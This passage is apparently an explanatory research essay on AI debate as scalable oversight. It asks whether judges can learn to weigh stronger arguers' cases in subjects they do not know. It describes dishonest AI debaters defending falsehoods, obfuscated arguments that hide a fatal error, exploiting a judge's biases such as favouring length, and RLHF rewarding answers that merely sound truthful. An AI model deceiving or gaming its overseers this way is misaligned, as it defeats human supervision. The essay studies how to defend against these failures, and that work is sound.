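# Can the skill of judging between stronger arguers be trained separately from knowledge of the subject?

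## The judge who knows less than the arguers

In AI safety research, debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is correct. The judge can be a person or another AI system, and usually knows less about the question than either side. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a partial answer to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate assumes that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side has the better case. If that ability is only knowledge of the subject, debate helps least on the questions where supervisors most need it. If it is partly a separate skill, a developer could train judges on questions with known answers and then have them judge questions whose answers are unknown.

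### Why the judge may be the weaker party

Companies already train language models using judgments of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank what a model writes, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. In a variant called RLAIF, another AI model does the scoring. Both methods depend heavily on whether the scorer can recognise a good answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a simple example in which a model writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

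*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful if the people scoring its answers cannot tell true from false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. One example is deciding how much a set of honesty tests reveals about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and approval stops being evidence of correctness.

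Using a model as the judge does not remove the gap in ability between judge and arguers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural for a developer to use the previous generation of a model as judge while training the next one, and they designed their experiments at Google DeepMind that way. The gap can be wide. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on abstract grid puzzles. Working alone, Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Flash solved 12.5%.

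An answer key would remove the difficulty, but a developer who has one can train on it directly and doesn't need a judge. Judges matter when there is no key, and Kenton and colleagues list such cases as open-ended research and summaries of very long documents.

A judge can know less than the arguers in two ways. Under information asymmetry, the arguers can see material that the judge cannot, such as a story or a file. Under capability asymmetry, everyone sees the same material, but the arguers reason about it better or know more. The puzzle experiment tested capability asymmetry, since the judge could see the whole puzzle and the proposed solution. The difference matters for training because a judge who lacks the text mostly needs someone to bring out the right passage, whereas a judge who can see everything has to check reasoning they could not have produced.

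### Debate, consultancy and the blind judge

Suppose a small firm stores its customers' passwords only in scrambled form, using a function called SHA-256. The owner, who knows no cryptography, wants to know whether the scrambling would protect her customers if a thief copied the list. One arguer has to defend "yes" and the other "no".

The first arguer explains that the function runs in only one direction. The same password always produces the same string of characters, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the password from the string. The second arguer accepts this but replies that a thief doesn't need to reverse the function. The thief can run a list of common passwords through it and look for matches, and a single graphics card can try billions a second. The first arguer answers that such a card would need hundreds of thousands of years to find a password of twelve random characters.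 The second agrees, but asks how many of the customers chose passwords like that.

By the end, the owner still cannot assess SHA-256. But she can see that the opening point was true and did not answer the point about guessing, and that the reply about random passwords covered only some of her customers. She also has her own idea of how people choose passwords. If she decides on "no", she is right. Security engineers recommend deliberately slow functions for storing passwords because of this kind of attack.

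Real protocols add rules to this outline. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then asked questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. Other researchers have one system propose an answer and a second criticise it, which also counts as debate here. Michael and colleagues summarise the hope behind all versions as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

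In consultancy, a single consultant tries to convince the judge of one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and doubled the length limit, so the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. A consultant defending "yes" to the firm's owner could explain at length why nobody can run the function backwards, answer each of her questions truthfully, and never mention guessing, so she would have to think of it herself.

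This consultancy design imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which a model deliberately argues for falsehoods. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), it also resembles the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But forcing a model to defend an answer it would not have given can make consultancy look weaker than it is, so Elasky and colleagues let their consultant argue for its own answer. A finding that debate beats that version of consultancy is stronger evidence for debate.

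A blind judge sees the question and the possible answers but no arguments. The term comes from Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on experiments at the AI company Anthropic. The firm's owner, guessing blind, might well say "no", reasoning that people seldom ask whether a safeguard is enough when it is, and she would be right without having judged any arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same type of baseline. Judges were more accurate with debate than with this baseline when the arguers could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks without that advantage, such as mathematics and coding, the results were mixed.

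### The question Irving and Askell asked

In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate of this kind in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments with people as both the debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether human judges were good enough for the method to work. Irving and Askell hoped that when both sides argued as well as possible, the most convincing argument would be the true and useful one. They also recognized that debate could magnify a judge's weaknesses as readily as the judge's strengths.

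Among other questions, they asked social scientists whether judging ability generalises across domains and whether training can make people better judges. They noted that expertise often fails to carry from one field to another, but conjectured that "argument evaluation could transfer where expertise does not". They offered no experiment to support this. Their long list of possible training methods included practice, peer review and argument mapping, in which people draw a diagram of an argument's claims and the links between them. They were encouraged by research on forecasting, where brief training had lasting effects.

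Irving and Askell thought debate could be trusted only if judging skill transfers between subjects. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody has an independent source of truth, but an experimenter can score a judge only on questions where somebody does. A judge's good record is therefore evidence of how well the judge would do on the questions debate is meant for only if the skill transfers. If it doesn't transfer even between two subjects that people understand well, Irving and Askell argued, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to new questions and to the arguments of highly capable AI debaters.

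If judging skill failed to transfer between, say, law and biology, that would be strong evidence against trained judges, but successful transfer would be weaker evidence for them, because the two subjects are closer to each other than either is to whatever a future system might argue about. Irving and Askell accepted this and listed the need for judging skill to generalise that far among their reasons to worry.

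One of their own trials shows a limit to how far judging can be separated from knowing the subject. They held a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with lay judges. One debate was about whether P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and BPP is the class it can solve efficiently with the help of random choices. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater. The honest debater never learned what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the mistake. Skill in weighing arguments could hardly have helped a judge who did not know what the arguments were about. For the next debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout.

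AISI describes its list of problems about human error as "inspired by the initial thinking from Irving and Askell, 2019", and like that work it starts with human raters who know less about the task than the model whose output they rate. The eight problems cover topics such as giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' verdicts and letting raters question the model, but not whether judging skill transfers from one subject to another. Seven years after the 2019 work, that question still gets less attention than its role in the argument would suggest.

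### What counts as judging better

Whether training improves a judge depends on what one measures, and the obvious measures can mislead. Discrimination is how well a judge's verdicts separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Response bias is a tendency to accept or reject answers regardless of their merits. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that prove right. Training could change any one of these without changing the others.

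The standard tools for the first two come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Let H be the share of true claims that a judge accepts and F the share of false claims that the same judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ ("d-prime") of zero. A companion formula, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], measures response bias. It is negative for a judge who leans towards accepting and positive for one who leans towards rejecting.

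Take a judge who hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones before a training course, and as many again after it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False claims accepted | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.42 | +0.14 |

The course made the judge more suspicious of true and false claims alike. He now rejects 70 falsehoods instead of 50, and an organiser who counted only those would call the course a success. But he also rejects 20 more truths, so his accuracy has not changed. His discrimination has not risen either, and the small drop in d′ is well within what chance would produce with so few claims.

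Accuracy did not change in this example only because the test contained equal numbers of true and false claims. The same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 53% to 69% if nine claims in ten were false, but lower it from 77% to 61% if nine in ten were true. A report of improved accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the mix of claims or, better, the acceptance rates for both true and false claims.

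Researchers studying AI judges have met the same problem. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Because accuracy can reward a judge who defaults to one verdict, they chose as their main measure a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. Adding a critic produced a real improvement in three of their five pairings of models. The share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers rejected stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for all four combinations of verdict and truth. For the judge in the table, it would go from 0.31 to 0.30.

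Calibration needs a judge who states probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p that a claim is true and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score. Sort the N verdicts into groups by stated probability, so that group k contains n_k verdicts at probability p_k, and let o_k be the share of claims in that group that turn out true. Let ō be the share of true claims overall. Then

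Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how much the share of true claims varies across the judge's groups. It is the closest of the three to discrimination. The third depends only on the mix of claims, so no judge can affect it.

Suppose a judge says "80%" about 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and "20%" about another 100, of which 30 are true. Her calibration error is 0.01, her resolution 0.04 and the last term 0.25, for a score of 0.22. If a trainer persuades her to say "70%" and "30%" instead, her calibration error disappears and her score improves to 0.21. The training is useful because people who rely on her verdicts now know how far to trust them, but she still sorts the claims into the same two piles, so she is no better at telling the stronger case from the weaker.

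Michael and colleagues used a different scoring rule for the same purpose. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. This rule penalizes false confidence heavily. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, while one who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong.

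A debate between two fixed answers removes the effect of a judge's general lean towards acceptance, because exactly one answer is correct and the judge must pick one. By the usual formula for such choices, an otherwise unbiased judge picks correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The judge in the table would choose correctly 72% of the time before the course and 71% after it, and the change in suspicion would not show in the results.

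Even with a forced choice, a judge may have other biases, such as favouring whoever speaks last, writes more or sounds more confident. Speaking order is the easiest to control. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both sides argue at the same time and used every debate in both orders. Length is harder to control. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic's texts grew until it was winning on almost every question, whether or not it was right. In those debates, the judge accepted or rejected a single answer from a proposer, so a bias towards accepting or rejecting can also return. Tone is harder still to control, because a confident manner sometimes does go with knowing the answer.

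### Subtracting what the judge already knew

A judge's score after a debate includes the answers it would have got right without the debate. Carro and colleagues asked for verdicts both before and after each debate. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the correct statement 85% of the time before reading the arguments and 90% of the time afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, though chance could account for that fall (p = .068). Without the earlier verdicts, debate would seem to have served both models fairly well.

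The usual way to keep this baseline low is to choose questions that the judge cannot answer alone. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions from a collection called QuALITY, about science fiction stories that their judges had not read. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Radhakrishnan used two-choice questions from the same collection with a model as the judge, and the blind judge got about 67% right. The model's training data may have included some of the stories, or the wording of the answers may have contained clues. A baseline measured with one kind of judge therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

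Training makes the subtraction more important, because a judge who practises on a subject also learns about the subject. Suppose that a judge's accuracy with arguments rises from 70% to 80% over a course. If the same course would have lifted a blind judge from 55% to 65%, the arguments contribute 15 points before and 15 points after, and the course has taught facts. The quantity of interest is

(A₂ − B₂) − (A₁ − B₁)

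where A is accuracy with arguments, B is accuracy without them, and the numbers mark before and after. The blind judge has to go through the same training for this to work, which is why Radhakrishnan trained one alongside the ordinary judge, on the same questions.

The subtraction is rough, and it breaks down near the top of the scale, because a judge who scores 95% blind can gain only five points from the arguments. It also misses knowledge that helps a judge follow a debate without helping her answer the question alone. After a week of reading about cryptography, the firm's owner might follow the debate much better but still be as unsure as before whether SHA-256 is enough. Her blind score would not change, so her gain from the debate would look like skill in judging. Detecting this requires a test on subjects the training did not cover.

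### Subject transfer and arguer transfer

Subject transfer is a gain that persists on subjects absent from the training, and arguer transfer is a gain that persists with arguers whose style or strength differs from those in the training. Combining familiar or new subjects with familiar or new arguers gives four tests. The entries assume that the experimenter has already subtracted the blind judge's score.

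| | Familiar arguers | New arguers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | The judge has learned something: background knowledge, these arguers' habits, or how to weigh arguments. | Arguer transfer. The habits of particular arguers cannot explain the gain; background knowledge still can. |
| New subject | Subject transfer. Background knowledge from the training cannot explain the gain; the arguers' habits still can. | Both kinds of transfer. Skill in weighing arguments is the likeliest explanation. |

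The lower left cell is the one most likely to mislead. In the password debate, the honest arguer twice conceded a true point before answering it. If this arguer does so habitually, and the firm's owner judges thirty debates on computer security between the same pair, she may notice that the side which concedes points tends to be right. That rule would work just as well on tax law or plumbing if the same two people were arguing, so an experimenter would record a gain on new subjects. It would fail as soon as a dishonest arguer learned to concede harmless points. Model judges can learn such rules too, and if the arguers are also being trained, their training will reward them for discovering the rule.

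New arguers should therefore include stronger ones. Irving and Askell wanted to know how judges perform when the debaters perform well, and they warned that people may be poor at lying because they lack practice or inclination. A judge who does well against poor liars may do worse against skilled ones. How new the subject is matters just as much, but there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Moving from one short story to another is a smaller step than moving from short stories to computer code.

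Transferring a skill is also different from applying a new belief to related questions. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one point corrected people's answers on a related point within the same topic, and they describe the benefit as carrying over. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value was 1.0, which is no statistical evidence of an effect. Even a clear result would have shown only that people drew conclusions from what they had just learned about, say, supersonic aircraft, and not whether they had become better judges of debates on other topics.

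Radhakrishnan sketched a test for the lower right cell. Researchers would train a judge and a debater together on several tasks with known answers. They would then stop training the judge and give it a new task, where a separate debater keeps learning how to win. If the judge's verdicts on the new task become reliable as the debater's arguments get stronger, then the judge has learned a skill that doesn't depend on the old subjects or the old opponent. In 2023 the obstacle was a shortage of suitable tasks.

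## What a judge can go on without knowing the subject

A judge who cannot assess the claims in a debate has to rely on other cues. If judging is a skill that transfers between subjects, those cues must appear in every subject. Philosophers were looking for them well before anyone proposed AI debate.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could be justified in believing one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts, and cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

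Most of these are no help when the two experts are copies of one AI system. Both copies share any credentials and the same track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best source. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people could not check it in 2000, but anyone there on the day will be able to, and a person who is repeatedly right about such things evidently knows something that others don't. A developer can test a model in the same way and learn how often it is right, but a judge can't use the result to work out which of two copies is right this time.

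A judge can't choose between the copies by looking at their interests either. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can use a difference like that to decide which reports to trust more. But both debaters are being trained to win, so the judge has equal reason to distrust each.

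On agreement, Goldman gives a short proof. Let X and Y be the events that two experts believe a claim H. The strength of their joint testimony is

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's follower might, the last bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Copies of the same model come close to this. Asking the model many times shows how consistent its answer is, but the copies will share any mistake it picked up in training. Models from other companies would provide better evidence, to the extent that their mistakes are independent.

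Goldman argues that a novice can learn something indirectly from how two experts argue. The experts' premises are mostly what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But suppose one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never manages to rebut her evidence. Even though the novice can't assess the rebuttals, he may take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, because coaching can produce both.

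Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks even the pattern of rebuttals is nearly worthless. He argues that in disputes such as the one over climate change, a rebuttal that convinces laypeople shows familiarity and rhetorical skill, both of which an industry's paid advocate can have. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

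This seems right for people, but it has less force for copies of one model, because they have the same knowledge and rhetorical skill. Goldman's inference also fails for them, since neither copy can be the greater expert. If one copy keeps failing to answer objections, the most likely explanations are chance and a bad position. So visibly arguing better can still be evidence of being right, but only if falsehoods are harder to defend than truths before this particular judge.

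How much evidence an unanswered objection provides depends on the arguers. Suppose debaters on the wrong side leave an objection unanswered in 60 debates out of 100, and debaters on the right side in 20. Then an unanswered objection should move a judge from even odds to three to one that the debater who left it is wrong. Training debaters against a judge who counts unanswered objections will teach both sides to reply to every objection. The two rates then converge, and counting unanswered objections no longer helps the judge unless the judge can tell whether a reply actually answers the objection.

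The firm's owner in the password example could do that only because she knew how people choose passwords, which is also knowledge, though not of cryptography.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the judge a smaller task than comparing two performances. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, usually far too large to read. A debate follows one path through the tree, with each side attacking where it thinks the other is weakest. If both sides are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals still learns something about which player is better by watching them play one game.

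One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18, and Bob disagrees. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half he thinks she has wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
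| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 57 |

The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and rules against Alice. Putting the false prime elsewhere wouldn't have helped her. Her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob can find it. The same procedure takes about forty rounds for the primes below a trillion.

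The judge never counts the primes, but still has to know what a prime is, be able to add and divide, and understand why an error in one half means an error in the total. The last step can also be hard. Checking by hand whether a number near a trillion is prime might mean dividing it by all 78,498 primes below a million, so it would be more sensible to trust a computer program.

Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to efficient computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little such a judge has to read. One debater writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge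 reads the gate's location, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who already knows how the circuit fits together and what each kind of gate does, so the judge still needs to know the rules that govern a step.

In ordinary subjects those rules can be harder to find. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a very long proof that ends in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But one debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that her denial contradicts what she has accepted. Levy similarly allows in a footnote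 that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, partly because the judge can build on what the experts agree about. Irving and colleagues expected their example to make readers uneasy, and they wondered whether a debater could get a flawed step past a judge who was checking the logic of words they didn't understand.

An informal debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows narrowing in ordinary language. The lying debater claimed to have a fast quantum algorithm for a logic problem that experts believe takes exponential time. The argument narrowed to one step, in which the algorithm took a small amount from one number, called an amplitude, and added it to another. The honest debater used his one permitted Wikipedia quotation to show that probabilities must sum to 1, and pointed out that probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. In an example with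 simpler numbers than the debaters used, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 are valid because their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, sum to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, which breaks the rule because their squares sum to 0.98.

All the judges identified the honest debater, though none of them were experts. They needed little more than school algebra to see the contradiction. But the liar finally replied that a measurement after each step would restore the total, and the honest debater answered that the rule must also hold before the measurement. Judging that answer takes some idea of what a physical law is. The experimenters offered the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

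### Willingham's objection

In *Critical Thinking* (2007), the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham asked whether schools can teach critical thinking and answered "not really". He argued that people who try to teach it assume it is like riding a bicycle, a skill that can be used anywhere once learned. He thought research in cognitive science had shown otherwise, because how people think depends on what they are thinking about. A student who is often told to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that he should, but he won't be able to do it if he knows little about the issue.

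Willingham's argument has two parts, and debate affects them differently. One part is about thinking of relevant considerations. General advice to consider the other side would not have led the firm's owner to think of password guessing, but an opposing arguer has every reason to raise it. So this part is a much stronger objection to judging a consultant's case without knowing the subject than to judging a debate that way.

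The other part is comprehension, where an opponent helps less. KQED, a public broadcaster, quotes Willingham as writing that readers who lack background knowledge "will not comprehend the author's claims in the first place". The judge in Irving and Askell's earlier computer science debate had this problem and misunderstood the question. Debaters can explain terms, and a judge can expose a misunderstanding by asking questions, but a judge who is confident in a misreading won't notice that anything is unclear and so won't ask.

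Willingham's position is also less absolute than his best-known answer suggests. In a later article, AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, he lists conventions of good thinking, such as offering evidence for claims and considering both sides. He says people can learn to think critically, though what counts as effective thinking varies by domain. In *How to teach critical thinking*, he accepts that explicit teaching has brought benefits in several subjects. Those benefits could occur with little transfer between subjects, so settling the question takes experiments in teaching people to reason.

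### Errors that neither side can find

Narrowing works only if somebody can find the bad step. Bob could find it because he could count primes. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported that in human debates on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

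Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split that into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one at every split could factor the number.

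Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that searching for factors is hard and checking the proof behind the quick test is easy, so failing to find an error in the proof means much more than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about physics, where they could build such arguments for every question they were studying and saw no obvious way to tell them from honest ones.

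In one recipe, a debater picks a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of those two claims. In a version built from formal logic, exactly one claim at each level is false, and every claim at that level is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels, one of 1,024 claims is false.

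Suppose a judge has time to check 50 of the 1,024. If the argument is honest, all 50 will be correct. If it is dishonest, all 50 will still be correct about 95% of the time. In both cases one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain an error. Whatever rule the judge follows, she can accept the honest argument at most about five percentage points more often than the dishonest one. A course could make her more trusting or more suspicious of long arguments, which would change her response bias, but it couldn't raise that limit, because she doesn't see the information she needs.

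The one solution is for the honest debater to give the judge good reason to expect that any error would have been found. Better judges might make better use of such a reason. But it will often rest on an expert's sense of which approaches to a problem tend to go wrong, which a layperson cannot check.

Barnes and Christiano accepted as judges for these experiments only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges were much like those a successful training programme would produce, people who reason well but don't know the subject. Such a judge can still rely on arguments short enough to check thoroughly, and on arguments that fail only if many of their steps fail.

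*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate instead of the judge. Alice, the prover, breaks her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges only the last round. Before that, the scoring depends on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next, and Alice gains from an inconsistency only if she has correctly named its direction.

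Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only 0.1, and after another such round by only 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding an error that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can, on average, keep Alice from gaining much this way while using about as much computation as she does, as long as the number of subclaims in each round stays small.

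The drawback is that honest provers need arguments that survive small doubts. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict has ρ = 4, because flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change it. An argument with a thousand steps that must all hold has ρ = 1,000. An honest prover can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the argument divides, so the reward for a fragile argument is practically zero.

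The protocol therefore handles obfuscation by rejecting unstable arguments, including true ones. That makes it less useful but not less safe, since Bob can still beat an unstable argument that is false. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the original version of the main theorem, then joined as co-authors, and the July 2026 revision claims only to mitigate obfuscation. AISI lists the protocol as untested and asks for trials with human participants. The protocol doesn't make the judge better at weighing arguments. The gain comes from Bob's estimates and the scoring, and the judge still has to decide one small claim correctly at the end.

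### The threshold model

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They pictured debate as an amplifier. An honest debater can help a judge who is able to check facts but doesn't know where to look, so she reaches answers she couldn't have reached alone. But a judge who readily accepts whatever confirms her views rewards debaters for supplying it, and ends up worse off than if nobody had argued.

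Majority voting is a simple analogy, because it turns a small difference in individual accuracy on either side of 50% into a very large difference in group accuracy. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 16% if each person is right 45% of the time.

A toy experiment by Irving and colleagues shows both kinds of amplification in one judge. Two players argued about which handwritten digit was in an image, and the judge, a small neural network trained on random pixels, received only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The network's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful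 lies clustered on particular confusions that a liar could exploit, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Unlike people arguing in ordinary language, who can misreport almost anything, the players couldn't misreport a pixel.

Irving and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition" and didn't know whether people are above the threshold. They noted that the region between success and failure might be very wide, and that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

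How much training helps depends on whether the threshold is sharp and whether it is the same for every question. A modest course could turn debate from harmful to useful for judges just below a sharp threshold, but would bring only a modest improvement if there is a wide middle region. If the threshold varies from question to question, a judge who has passed it in one subject may be well below it in the next, even though her skill hasn't changed.

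### Predictions for subject transfer

The accounts disagree about where a trained judge's gains should carry over.

| Account | Gains should persist | Gains should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's indirect evidence | In any subject where the weaker case leaves objections unanswered | In every subject, once arguers learn to reply to everything |
| Checking the last step | Where debaters can reach a step that the judge understands | Where the last step depends on ideas the judge lacks |
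| Willingham's objection | In subjects the judge already knows something about | In unfamiliar subjects |
| Obfuscated arguments | Where arguments are short or robust | Where arguments are long and fragile, even in familiar subjects |
| Threshold model | On questions where the judge is above the threshold | On questions where the judge is below it, and stronger arguers should make verdicts worse |

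Willingham's account and Irving and Askell's conjecture about transfer differ most clearly on how a judge should spend her next hour of training. On Willingham's account, people who have practised judging debates on law and will soon judge debates on biology should gain more from an hour of studying biology than from another hour of judging law debates. If the skill of evaluating arguments transfers, the extra hour of judging should improve their verdicts on biology too, but not their ability to answer the biology questions without seeing a debate.

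## Experiments in teaching people to weigh arguments and spot deception

Psychologists have been training people on one task and testing them on another since 1901. Few of these tests resemble a debate, but they show whether an abstract rule learned on one subject helps on another, and whether training makes people better at telling good cases from bad ones or only harder to convince.

### Transfer through shared elements

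The earliest results were discouraging. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s until they were much faster, and tested them on marking other kinds of words before and after. In the first paper of the series, they tested six people on one task, trained them on a similar one and repeated the first test. Practice could leave the similar skill unimproved or even make it worse. They concluded that the benefit of practice carries over only where two tasks have identical elements. A few years later Thorndike wrote that training the mind means developing "thousands of particular independent capacities".

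A study of six people with no untrained comparison group can't establish much. The idea of shared elements is still useful because it raises the question of what counts as an element. Debates on law and biology share little vocabulary, but in both an arguer may generalise from a handful of cases.

### One statistical rule, many subjects

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it came from. In one of their test problems, an old man who has played two slot machines for years says that the left one is the better bet. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, does better on the right one, and decides that the old man is wrong. People can answer well without any special knowledge of slot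 machines, by pointing out that Keith has seen only a few spins.

The first experiment had 347 participants, adults and high-school students from New Jersey. One group read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. A second read three worked examples, and a third did both, which took about 25 minutes. For comparison, a fourth group had no training and a fifth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example. A coder who didn't know each person's group scored the written answers.

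| Training | Answers using a statistical idea | Share of those judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

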